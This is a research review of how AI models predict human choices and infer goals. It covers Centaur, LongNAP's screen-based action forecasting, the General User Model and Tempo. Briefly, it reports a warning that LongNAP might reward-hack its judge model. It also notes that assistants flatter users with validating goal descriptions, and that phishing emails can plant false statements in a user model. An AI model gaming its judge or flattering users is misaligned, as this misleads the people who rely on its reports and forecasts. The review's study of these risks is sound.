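Phone records show where people went, but not what else they could have done or what they hoped to gain. Laboratory experimenters can control both, and they do so in two kinds of experiment. In goal-inference experiments, people watch a character act and judge what it wants, and researchers check whether a model makes the same judgements. In choice experiments, people make decisions themselves, and researchers check whether a model predicts them.

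### Whether models judge goals as people do

Baker and colleagues used animations of a dot moving through a maze with three possible destinations to test their 2009 theory that people understand each other by inverse planning. Some mazes had a gap in a wall, so a dot that ignored the gap was probably not heading for the destination behind it. Sixteen participants watched part of each path and rated how likely each destination was. The best version of the model assumed that the dot could change its goal on the way, and its estimates had a correlation of about 0.98 with the participants' average ratings. The correlation was a little over 0.8 for a version that assumed one fixed goal.

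*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a model that infers beliefs as well as desires. In its animations, a hungry student looks for lunch on a campus with three kinds of food truck (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) and two parking spots, one of them hidden behind a building. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and had hoped to find it round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears. The model produces the same inference. Its inferences correlated with the ratings of 16 participants at about 0.9 or higher for what the student wanted, and less closely but still strongly for what the student believed.

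These correlations are impressive, but a model's estimates could still differ from people's by more than the correlations suggest. A model that gave estimates of 0.7 whenever people said 0.9, and 0.55 whenever they said 0.6, would correlate perfectly with them even though its estimates were much less certain. Averaging the ratings also hides differences between observers.

People seem to depart from inverse planning when an actor has many possible routes. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) gives the example of a robot that must assemble a key from three parts to open either an orange door or a green one. The robot's path is not the shortest way to collect the orange parts, so an ideal observer would guess green. People often guess orange because they can't work through every route and favour plans that are easy to predict.

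Nakahashi and Yamada had 47 adults in Japan watch an agent collect coloured shapes to build something, and rate four candidates for what it was building in each of nine puzzles. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.765 with full inverse planning, which weighs every possible route, and 0.916 with a model that gives extra weight to easily predicted plans. The full model did worst when the agent still had several kinds of shape to collect. The puzzles were designed to make the two models disagree, so the difference is probably smaller in everyday scenes. A few participants' ratings matched the full model better.

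If the agent in these puzzles is efficient, full inverse planning identifies what it is building more accurately than the model that agrees with the observers, which repeats their mistakes. Agreement with human observers is therefore not evidence that a model has found the true goal. The maze animations had no true goal, because the experimenters drew the paths. Testing accuracy requires actors whose goals the researchers know, such as the five players in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' maze and spelling tasks.

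### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices. The researchers collected records of 60,092 people making 10,681,650 choices in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote out each person's session in English to create a dataset called Psych-101. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on this dataset. They kept the original model fixed and trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. The training counted only errors in predicting participants' responses, not errors in predicting the experimenters' text.

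The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested 14 specialised models, most of them from cognitive science, and Llama without the extra training. The specialised models include prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, and models of how people learn from rewards.

Each model's score is its negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models 0.56 and Llama 0.58. A model that always gave the person's actual choice a probability of exp(−0.44), or about 64 per cent, would score 0.44. The table converts all the scores to probabilities in this way.

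| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A familiar kind of task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None |

Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. The improvement was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, because individual choices vary so much.

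The comparison also favours Centaur because the researchers gave each specialised model a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to adjust to that person. Psychologists usually fit specialised models to each individual. In the task with a third option, the specialised model used parameters from a task with two options and did little better than guessing at random. The model transferred badly, but we can't tell from this result how well a psychologist could have modelled the new task.

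Later work suggests that a model doesn't need to be very large to predict new participants' choices in experiments included in its training data. Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. With enough added parameters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Size mattered much more on 18 experiments outside the training data, where only three of the 14 models did better than the best model not trained on human choices.

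### Whether the predictions depend on the task

A model could predict choices well without using the task. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the buttons do. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed the description of the task but left the earlier choices, and found that Centaur still beat specialised models. When they removed the earlier choices in other tasks, Centaur did worse than the specialised models.

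Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered their text in three ways. In one task, participants see a tree with a certain number of leaves and branches, press I to plant it or J to reject it, and learn how many points it would have earned. In one condition, Liu and Ding deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, choices and points. In another, they deleted everything except the choices. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time and ignore everything else.

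Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with misleading ones. When given only the choices, it still beat them on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and does not truly understand the instructions. But on every task it did better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

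The test with the misleading instruction seems to be weak evidence for their conclusion. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and in this test the instruction to press J came before a record of someone who often pressed I. A careful person asked to predict the next choice would also conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction. The test with only the choices is stronger evidence. No model can tell from a string of letters what the next tree looks like, so Centaur's success there must come from patterns in the choices.

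Oh and Gobet tested the same idea on 27 experiments, using eight of their own models instead of Centaur. They measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing survived each change:

R = (ln k − loss after the change) / (ln k − loss with the full text)

The loss is the negative log-likelihood, and k is the number of possible responses, so ln k is the loss from guessing at random. R is 1 if the loss is zero and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

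| Text given to the model | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Instructions cut to a list of responses, with phrases such as "a shape" and "some points" replacing the details | −0.12 |
| Only the list of responses and the earlier choices | −0.26 |

Removing the details of what participants saw and earned accounted for 75.7 per cent of the total loss, and removing the instructions accounted for 12.5 per cent. So these models depend heavily on the task, though much less on its instructions. Oh and Gobet point out that their set includes the two sequential tasks on which Xie and Zhu recovered good accuracy from earlier choices, but that these two tasks are not typical of it.

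The negative values mean that the models did worse than guessing, which happens only when a model is confidently wrong. This suggests that the altered text misled the models as well as depriving them of information. A model trained from the start on earlier choices alone might predict better than these did, so the results, which show what the trained models used, do not measure how much could be predicted from people's earlier choices.

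Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. In one, participants picked the odd one out of three objects. The order of the trials carried no information, and shuffling them barely changed the models' predictions. In the other, participants chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Shuffling changed the predictions in this experiment, as it should, because each offer depended on the participant's previous answer.

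### Whether Centaur can stand in for a participant

Psychologists could try out experiments cheaply if a model could simulate a participant, but this is harder than predicting a real participant's next choice. Suppose someone picks one slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then picks a second machine 50 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right in 98 of the 99 cases after the first. If the same rule makes the choices itself, it stays with the first machine forever, even after that machine stops paying.

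Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur generate choices in three tasks. In a version of the slot-machine task, one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the chances swapped after 50 trials. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly to the other machine after the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted choices less accurately than Centaur but switched in a more lifelike way. The choices to be predicted in this task came from a standard learning model, so the comparison is with simulated people.

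The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test was not in Centaur's training data. Participants have to work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur kept using old rules, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people did. A specialised model was better than Centaur at predicting people's choices and at producing lifelike ones.

The evidence conflicts on the third task, in which people choose between two options either once or six times. People explore more when they have more choices left. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur. But Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of simulation and reported that Centaur explored about as much as people did and earned a similar reward, an average of 54.1 points against people's 52.8. The two groups measured exploration differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

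Binz and colleagues also report some successes that are hard to dismiss. In a task that separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was last rewarded, simulated runs of Centaur included both types and mixtures of the two, as human participants do. In another simulation, Centaur had to predict the choices of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. It predicted people's choices with 64 per cent accuracy and the agent's with 35 per cent, and the original participants were also much better at predicting people. The 64 per cent figure comes only from this simulation, though Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives it as Centaur's accuracy across its experiments.

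Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits, pointing to its ability to recall far more digits than people can and to respond with superhuman speed (*Science*, 2025). *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a model that behaved like a person in such tests would not explain why people behave as they do. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. These objections matter a lot to a psychologist looking for a theory of the mind, but much less to someone who only needs a forecast.

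### New tasks and individual people

Centaur's creators had not responded to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's results by the time it published its article. They have since tested Centaur on more tasks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, which covers about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than the same model did before it was trained on human choices, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This is good evidence that Centaur learned more than the details of the original 160 experiments, though it doesn't answer the criticism that Centaur makes a poor simulated participant.

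The 2026 paper mainly studies the training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. The researchers compared models from three families before and after this training and found that they were worse at predicting people afterwards, by 0.11 standard deviations for those trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The researchers suggest that training a model to give correct answers removes some of what it had learned about human errors. Although the differences are small, the chatbot version of a model is probably not the best one available for predicting what people will do.

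They also told the models about each participant, including age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The effect on predictions of individual choices ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was negligible even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour. The models may have been bad at using such facts. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a short profile will enable a language model to predict what a particular person will do.

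A record of what the same person did in a different task might be more useful. Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows individuals from one experiment to another, so neither can show whether, for example, a cautious gambler is also a patient saver. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another, given descriptions of both tasks.

### How much of the predictable variation a theory captures

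Even the best theory leaves some irreducible error. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a measure that allows for it:

completeness = (error of a simple rule − error of the theory) / (error of the simple rule − lowest achievable error)

Suppose many people say how much a lottery ticket is worth to them. A simple rule predicts that everyone will give the ticket's average payout, and its average squared error is 10. The best possible prediction from the ticket's description alone is people's average answer, which still has an error of 6 because people disagree. A theory with an error of 6.2 achieves 3.8 of the possible 4-point reduction, so it is 95 per cent complete, although most of the original error remains. Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory was about 95 per cent complete for real data on how people value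 simple lotteries.

In *The Theory Is Predictive, but Is It Complete?* (2017), Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan studied how people make up sequences of coin flips that are meant to look random. They found that existing theories captured only about 15 per cent of the predictable variation in these sequences.

Like the ceilings on predictability, completeness depends on what information the predictor has. Binz and colleagues estimated a limit on accuracy for two of Centaur's tasks, choices between gambles and choices between earlier and later payments. Centaur exceeded the limit on both, as the neural network in Lyon exceeded the estimated limit for movement. The estimate treated each choice separately, but Centaur could also use the person's earlier choices. When the researchers gave Centaur one choice at a time, it did about as well as the specialised models and reached only about half of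 the limit. Its advantage over older theories on these two tasks therefore came from the earlier choices.

When a model predicts choices better than a theory does, the gap can also help researchers improve the theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues scored this rule using a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The rule scored 181.7, and Centaur scored 72.5.

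The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted much better than the rule. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting positive ratings and trusting the more reliable experts, which scored 71.7. The new rule is easy to understand and fits the choices as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters.

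### What the laboratory controls and what it leaves out

Many of these measurements are possible only because the experimenter wrote the list of options. With two buttons, random guessing has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so any improvement is easy to measure. The researcher who opens a dashboard after harsh reviews could do thousands of other things next, and nobody has a list of them.

The experimenter also sets the payoffs, which avoids much of the problem of working out what people want. If one slot machine pays out more often, choosing the other looks like exploration or a mistake, because participants presumably want the points. That assumption can be wrong, since a bored participant who wants to go home may press the same button until the session ends, regardless of the payoffs.

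Sessions are also short, with a median length in Psych-101 of 4,183 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. A session can show that someone tends to repeat a choice, but not that they keep a weekly routine, abandon a project or change their mind after a month. Participants usually play for points or small sums, so the data are weak evidence of how the same people would choose a job or decide whether to have an operation. Binz and colleagues add that Psych-101 leans heavily towards people from rich, Western countries and excludes any experiment they could not write out in words.

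## Predicting actions and goals from phone and computer records

People using their own phones and computers choose among options that no experimenter has listed. Early researchers simplified the problem by predicting actions from small, fixed sets. Davison and Hirsh (1998), in *Predicting Sequences of User Actions*, logged about 168,000 commands that 77 people, mostly students, typed into UNIX computers. The average person used 77 different commands. Their program kept a table of how likely each command was to follow each other command, giving more weight to recent use. Its first guess was right 39.9 per cent of the time, and the right command was among its top five guesses almost 75 per cent of the time. Gorniak and Poole (2000), in *Predicting Future User Actions by Observing Unmodified Applications*, instead searched the log for the longest earlier stretches that matched what the user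 had just done. They correctly predicted about 79 per cent of students' actions in a program for teaching search algorithms, where students often repeated one action many times in a row.

Whole command lines, which include file names and options, are harder to predict. Madani, Bui and Yeh (2009), in *Prediction and Discovery of Users' Desktop Behavior*, tried to predict them for 168 people, who each used about 470 different lines on average. The program's first guess was right 30 per cent of the time, and its top five guesses included the right line 51 per cent of the time. About 17 per cent of the lines were new to the person's log, so the program could not have predicted them. Habits also changed, so when the researchers stopped updating the program partway through one scientist's log, its accuracy fell until it did worse than a rule that listed the last five different commands.

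Shops and streaming services predict which item a person will choose from a much larger but still fixed set, their catalogue. Some now use generative recommenders, which produce the next item from a person's history much as a language model produces the next word. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a test of one on the homepage of 1688, a Chinese wholesale site. For 15 days in September and October 2026, the site assigned users at random to different recommenders. The value of goods sold was 3.4 per cent higher with the new model than with the site's existing generative recommender (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 6.1), and 25.3 per cent higher than with a traditional one. These are large commercial effects, but they do not necessarily mean that the new model predicts better. The recommender chose what people saw, so it may have forecast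 what they already wanted or shown them things they would not otherwise have thought of buying.

### Recording and labelling a month of phone use

Shaikh and colleagues trained LongNAP, the next-action predictor from the start of this report, on part of an existing collection of about 170 million screenshots from 257 adults' phones. They selected 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day for four weeks in March and April 2021. This gave them 1.9 million screenshots, covering 1,837 hours of use.

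A program called NAPsack infers what a person did from screenshots. It gives batches of consecutive screenshots to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and the model describes each action in a short phrase, such as "Clicked the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar". The 20 logs yielded 359,219 of these labels, each covering about 15 seconds of activity such as gaming, shopping, banking or messaging.

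To test such labels, the researchers recorded three ten-minute sessions on a computer and produced 354 reference descriptions. A language model then rated how well NAPsack's labels matched the references, from 0 to 1. The labels scored 0.70 when the vision-language model received both images and a record of clicks and keystrokes, and 0.60 when it received only images. The phone collection contains no clicks or keystrokes, so its labels came from a set-up close to the images-only one. Even 0.60 may be too high, because the researchers made the reference descriptions by correcting the best model-written ones.

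*NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging figure for a richer record. One volunteer wore camera glasses on and off for 126 days, recording almost 800 hours of video, and a model described the volunteer's actions. Human checkers found no error in 88 per cent of the segments they examined, and most of the errors were details such as confusing the left hand with the right. But the model was also given information about where the volunteer was looking and what people were saying, which phone screenshots don't show.

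When labels are wrong, LongNAP trains on actions that never happened, and a correct forecast can look wrong in testing.

### How LongNAP forecasts and learns

LongNAP is a version of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It receives the descriptions of the last 16 actions, along with screenshots for the last two, and then works through four steps:

1. It writes a brief guess about what the user is doing. After training, these guesses are about ten tokens long and read like search queries, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube".
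2. A search program looks for earlier notes that share words with the guess, and returns up to five that don't repeat each other.
3. LongNAP combines the guess, the notes and the recent actions in a longer passage of reasoning, about 85 tokens on average.
4. It forecasts the next eight actions.

The search program strongly favours recent notes. It multiplies each note's relevance score by exp(−0.5 × age in days), so a note from yesterday keeps 61 per cent of its score and one from a week ago keeps 3 per cent. An old note can still rank first if it matches much better than anything newer.

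Nobody has to mark the forecasts by hand, because they can be checked against what the user does next. LongNAP makes four attempts at each forecast, and a judge model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scores each attempt by comparing it with the next eight labelled actions. Training then makes LongNAP more likely to reason and forecast as it did in the better attempts. If the scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, for example, training reinforces the last attempt because it is well above the average of 0.35. The search queries improve too, since queries that find useful notes tend to lead to better forecasts. LongNAP saves the reasoning from the best attempt as a new note.

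The researchers went through each log in chronological order, so that no note could contain information from the future. They trained on the first two weeks, used the third to choose the best version of the model, and tested it on the fourth.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows the average scores for the 20 people. "Similar past actions" means the model also received earlier actions from the log that resembled the latest ones.

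| Method | Trained on the person's log | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LongNAP | Yes | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with similar past actions | No | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with the latest actions only | No | 0.26 |
| Qwen, conventionally fine-tuned | Yes | 0.21 |
| Qwen with similar past actions | No | 0.20 |
| Qwen with the latest actions only | No | 0.18 |

Conventional fine-tuning used the same underlying model and the same logs as LongNAP but scored only 0.21, so most of LongNAP's advantage comes from how it learned. Gemini had no training on the logs, so the comparison with Gemini can't show how well a larger model would do if trained the same way.

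Shaikh and colleagues count a forecast as well aligned if it scores at least 0.5. A forecast can reach that score with the right activity but some wrong steps. In one example that scored 0.6, the forecast was that the person would open a browser, go to a dashboard of experiments, adjust a chart and inspect the results. The person did open the browser and scroll through the dashboard, but then clicked on a different chart and switched to a command-line window.

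A forecast can also get the activity right and still score far below 0.5. One user clicked on eight price markers in a row on a map of homes. The forecast was that the user would filter the homes by price, open a listing and go back to the map. It scored 0.20, although a reader would correctly conclude from it that the user was looking for somewhere to live. The score measures whether the steps match, so it can understate how well a model has recognised a goal.

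LongNAP's forecasts met the 0.5 standard for being well aligned 17.1 per cent of the time. When it made 20 forecasts for the same moment, at least one met the standard 36.3 per cent of the time, but this is useful only to someone who can tell which one. Agreement among the 20 gives some indication of when to trust a forecast, although most forecasts failed even when agreement was closest. Single forecasts passed 25.9 per cent of the time when the 20 agreed most and 10.3 per cent when they agreed least.

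These figures are lower than the 39.9 per cent that Davison and Hirsh achieved in 1998, but the tasks are very different. Their program had to name one command, usually from a few dozen, while LongNAP has to describe eight actions in a row with no list to choose from. A forecaster with an independent 80 per cent chance of being right about each action would get all eight right only 17 per cent of the time. But the judge doesn't require all eight to be right, so LongNAP's accuracy on single actions is probably well below 80 per cent.

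### Differences between people

LongNAP's scores for individual people ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, and it beat the best alternative for all 20 people, by between 0.04 and 0.17. One of the two highest scores was for someone who used their phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, and Gemini did nearly as well there. LongNAP led by much more, 0.39 to 0.24, for a person who looked at houses during the day and switched between social media apps at night. The researchers suspect that people who repeat similar tasks every day are easier to predict by any method.

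A single LongNAP model trained on ten people scored about 0.26 on average when tested on five others, against 0.23 for Gemini when given similar past actions. For two of the five people, the scores were equal. LongNAP could build up notes about each new person as it went along, but its parameters had not been adjusted to them. Models trained on each of these five people individually had averaged 0.38, so most of LongNAP's advantage came from training on the individual. Similarly, Davison and Hirsh had found that starting a person's table of commands from everyone else's averages did not improve its accuracy. Ten people is a very small training set, though, and a model trained on thousands might do much better with strangers.

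### What the notes and the reasoning contribute

The researchers retrained LongNAP for five of the people with one part missing each time.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full LongNAP | 0.38 |
| Log in random order during training | 0.34 |
| No notes | 0.32 |
| No written reasoning | 0.30 |

The notes helped some people's models much more than others'. Removing them lowered one person's score from 0.36 to 0.29 and raised another's from 0.41 to 0.42.

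It is harder to say why the reasoning helps. Without it, LongNAP has to search with the raw description of the latest actions and can retrieve only past actions, without any interpretation of them. The drop to 0.30 could mean that LongNAP benefits from working out what the person is trying to do, or mainly that a short guess makes a better search query than a list of clicks.

Gemini models wrote the labels, supplied the training reward and gave the final scores, so LongNAP could have gained a few points just by learning how Gemini describes things.

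Meng and colleagues found some support for using a language model as a judge. They asked people to rank candidate descriptions by how closely they matched what had happened at 350 moments, then compared the rankings with those of automatic judges. Four language models agreed with people's preferences in 88 to 91 per cent of comparisons, while people agreed with one another in 86 per cent.

That test used descriptions from models that had not been trained to score well with the judge. LongNAP was trained that way, and the LongNAP paper warns that longer training could lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without forecasting better. Training stopped because the money ran out while the scores were still rising, so with more training the model might have made better forecasts or might have begun to exploit the judge.

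### Inferring goals

An inference about someone's goal can't be checked by waiting to see what they do next, because the log records only their actions. One solution is to use records in which the goal is already known. *SummAct* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) used collections of web and phone sessions that pair each sequence of actions with its intended task. In one session, someone selects "Pickup" on a restaurant site, enters Boston, chooses 5 p.m. on 18 March and changes the number of guests from two to one. A language model groups these actions into smaller goals, such as setting the location, and then summarises them in a sentence. The best summaries had a similarity of 0.842 to the recorded goals, on a scale where 1 means an identical match.

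In tasks like this, the goal is almost a summary of the clicks. The clicks don't show why the person wants a meal for one in Boston, and in everyday life nobody has written down the reason. Researchers who want to infer broader goals therefore have to ask the people they study whether the inferences are right.

### The General User Model

A user model is a system's stored representation of one person's habits, goals and preferences. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces the General User Model, which consists of statements in English, each with a confidence from 1 to 10. It can use screenshots, notifications, emails or almost anything else a language model can read.

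Suppose the first author is writing a paper and occasionally watches a video about ice cream. The system first generates an explanation of what this suggests, then a statement such as "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6. Later the author sends ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The system searches for related statements, finds the earlier one, revises it to say that the author is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes, and raises the confidence to 10.

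The system also estimates how quickly each statement will go out of date. A statement that someone is a PhD student should remain true for years, but a statement that they are fixing a memory leak may be false by the evening. A separate filter tries to block anything the person would not expect the system to record, such as a banking password.

Some statements go well beyond what is on the screen. If the screen shows a wedding invitation, the statement that the person has an invitation gets full confidence. The statement that they need to buy or rent a suit gets 4 out of 10, because the invitation is weaker evidence for it.

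In the main accuracy test, 18 people exported their last 200 emails, and the system read them in order. Each person then judged 30 statements as true or false, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. They also compared statements from different versions side by side.

| Version | Statements judged correct | Comparisons won | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 62% | 0.17 |
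| No search for related statements | 73% | 46% | 0.36 |
| Each email considered separately, no confidence given | 74% | 42% | None |

The three versions were about equally accurate, because a system can easily make true statements by keeping them obvious. For example, it could score 100 per cent by repeating that the user has an email account. The side-by-side comparisons are more informative, and in them people clearly preferred the full system's statements.

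The full system's Brier score of 0.17 was only slightly better than it would have got by giving every statement the same probability. If 76 per cent of statements were true, giving each a 76 per cent chance would score 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.18, although nobody could have known the right percentage in advance. The system's confidence ratings may still be good at separating stronger statements from weaker ones. Participants judged every statement with a confidence of 10 to be correct, and most of the calibration error came from ratings that were too low. Without the search for related statements, the ratings did worse than giving every statement a 50 per cent chance.

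One participant complained about a confident statement that was completely wrong. The system had treated the contents of a phishing email as evidence of the participant's interests. Methods such as inverse planning infer goals from people's actions, but receiving an email is not an action by the recipient. Opening, answering or deleting it would be better evidence.

This kind of mistake is also a security problem, because anyone who can send a person an email or show them an advertisement may be able to insert false statements into their user model. Some other errors came from narrow data. Several models overemphasized one hobby or a recent purchase, and a participant said that the emails in that account were "not representative of my life".

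*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) has since described an assistant that watches a person's desktop and uses the General User Model's method to produce statements.

### Tempo and the reasons behind actions

Knowing that somebody is planning a move doesn't explain why they want to move. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a system for inferring people's long-term goals from a week of computer use. The paper calls these goals strivings, a term from the psychologist Robert Emmons for pursuits that a person keeps returning to in different parts of life.

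Tempo infers strivings in stages. It groups single operations, such as scrolling through search results, into actions that each have an immediate purpose. It then groups actions into activities, which can extend over several days and programs. The first author had watched classical music, ordered food, looked into health-monitoring services and followed election news. Tempo grouped these into one activity, which it labelled managing homesickness and cultural identity. From this and other activities, it inferred a striving to preserve cultural identity and family ties while living abroad.

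Each grouping is an interpretation, and a different one might fit just as well. For example, someone might compare living costs in an unfamiliar city and message their partner about its schools. They could be trying to provide a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a community where they no longer feel they belong. Sapkota and colleagues argue that "more data or better models cannot always resolve this ambiguity".

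Both explanations are ordinary, unlike the strangest cases in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so assuming that the person is fairly rational does not help to choose between them. More data would often help, but not always, because a person can have both motives at once or may not have decided which matters more.

Tempo therefore takes input from the user at two points. Before recording starts, the user answers twelve questions about their circumstances and priorities. Afterwards, they can reword, merge, move or delete Tempo's conclusions, and later inferences must keep those changes. In one case, Tempo had inferred that the first author was trying to build a professional reputation, partly from messages about ethics approval and paper logistics. The author was only doing administrative work. Once the author removed that activity, Tempo reassigned the messages to research and merged two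 strivings into one.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week, then rated the strivings it had inferred without knowing which of three versions had produced each one. The full system's strivings averaged 1.25 for accuracy on a scale from −3 to +3, and 80 per cent of them scored at least 1. The share was 79 per cent for both simpler versions.

"Accuracy" here refers only to whether a striving had a factual basis in the person's observed behaviour. A separate question covered whether the striving reflected the person's priorities. On that question the versions differed, with the full system averaging 1.46 and the version that had not seen the answers to the twelve questions averaging 1.16.

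That improvement is difficult to interpret because the answers may have helped Tempo interpret its observations, or Tempo may have just repeated people's stated priorities. Two participants' comments suggest that it sometimes relied too much on the answers. One thought it had read their questionnaire into mundane actions, and another objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer".

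Grouping actions into activities first seems to have been more clearly useful. Participants also rated each version's whole set of strivings, including whether it reflected what mattered to them and not just what they happened to do. On this question, the version that went straight from screen recordings to strivings averaged 0.07. The version with the intermediate stages but no questionnaire averaged 0.79, and the full system averaged 0.57. The questionnaire cannot explain the increase from 0.07 to 0.79, because neither of those versions used it.

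Work dominated the results because participants mostly used their computers for work. They said health and relationships were central to their goals, but much of that part of their lives happened away from the screen.

### What people's own judgements can show

People are not very good at judging whether descriptions of themselves are accurate. They read vague personality descriptions, like those in horoscopes, as unique to them, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Language models may make this worse, because training on human feedback tends to make them say what people want to hear. Sapkota and colleagues report that several participants accepted Tempo's strivings without checking the evidence because the strivings felt validating.

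Some of the General User Model's successes could be examples of the same effect. One statement that a participant marked as correct was that they value their privacy and are interested in how their personal information is used. Another was that they know investments can lose money. Almost anyone would agree with both. A third, that the participant found notifications from the website Academia.edu annoying, is much more specific, so it is better evidence that the system had learned something.

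To measure the problem, researchers could mix in statements about somebody else. If people accepted 70 per cent of those, then accepting 76 per cent of the statements about themselves would be very weak evidence that those statements were accurate. Each study instead compared versions of one system, all of which used the participant's own data. These comparisons can show which version people prefer, but not whether it is more accurate or just more flattering.

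Rejections are usually more informative than acceptances, at least for plain facts. A person who says they are not changing careers is almost certainly right, as was the recipient of the phishing email. With motives, people may reject statements that are true but unwelcome. One participant in the email study said a statement was "not wrong per se", but felt strange to see in writing. A less candid person might have marked it as false. People also may not know their own motives. One participant couldn't correct a goal that Tempo got wrong, explaining, "I don't really know what the goal is myself". That participant wanted Tempo to offer several alternatives, but such a list could easily influence the answer.

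Reading an inference can change how people describe themselves. One participant said that a version of Tempo described them in words they would never have used about themselves, but should consider using in future. The description may have captured something the participant had missed. It may also have given them an appealing new way to think about themselves. In that case, the description partly caused their agreement, so the agreement can't confirm that the description was accurate.

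Being recorded also changed how people behaved. One of Tempo's participants worked harder than usual during the recorded week, another resisted distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. A log of such a week is a poor basis for predicting an ordinary one, but it could be quite good evidence of how these people would like to behave, or at least how they would like to appear. A few participants said they became less aware of the recording as the week went on, so the effect may fade in longer studies.

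Researchers could test some claims about a person's goals without self-report by working out what different goals would lead the person to do. For example, someone who wants to move for the sake of their children's education should lose interest in a city on learning that its schools are bad, while someone who mainly wants to get away should be more willing to go there anyway. A researcher could write down both predictions and wait to see which fits what the person does. But the test depends on the person coming across a city with bad schools while the system is recording, which may not happen in a week of screenshots.

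## How prediction helps an assistant cooperate

To coordinate, two people sharing a small kitchen only need to predict each other's next action. If one is about to reach for the knife, the other can start with the peeler without knowing what the first is making. Assistance also requires knowing the partner's goal. A helper who wants to fetch the next ingredient has to know which dish the cook is making, because a helper who only predicts, even perfectly, that the cook will pick up the knife still doesn't know whether to bring onions or tomatoes.

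### Coordinating with a partner

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied coordination in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it on a plate, which earns both of them 20 points. Both know the goal, so each only has to work out what the other will do.

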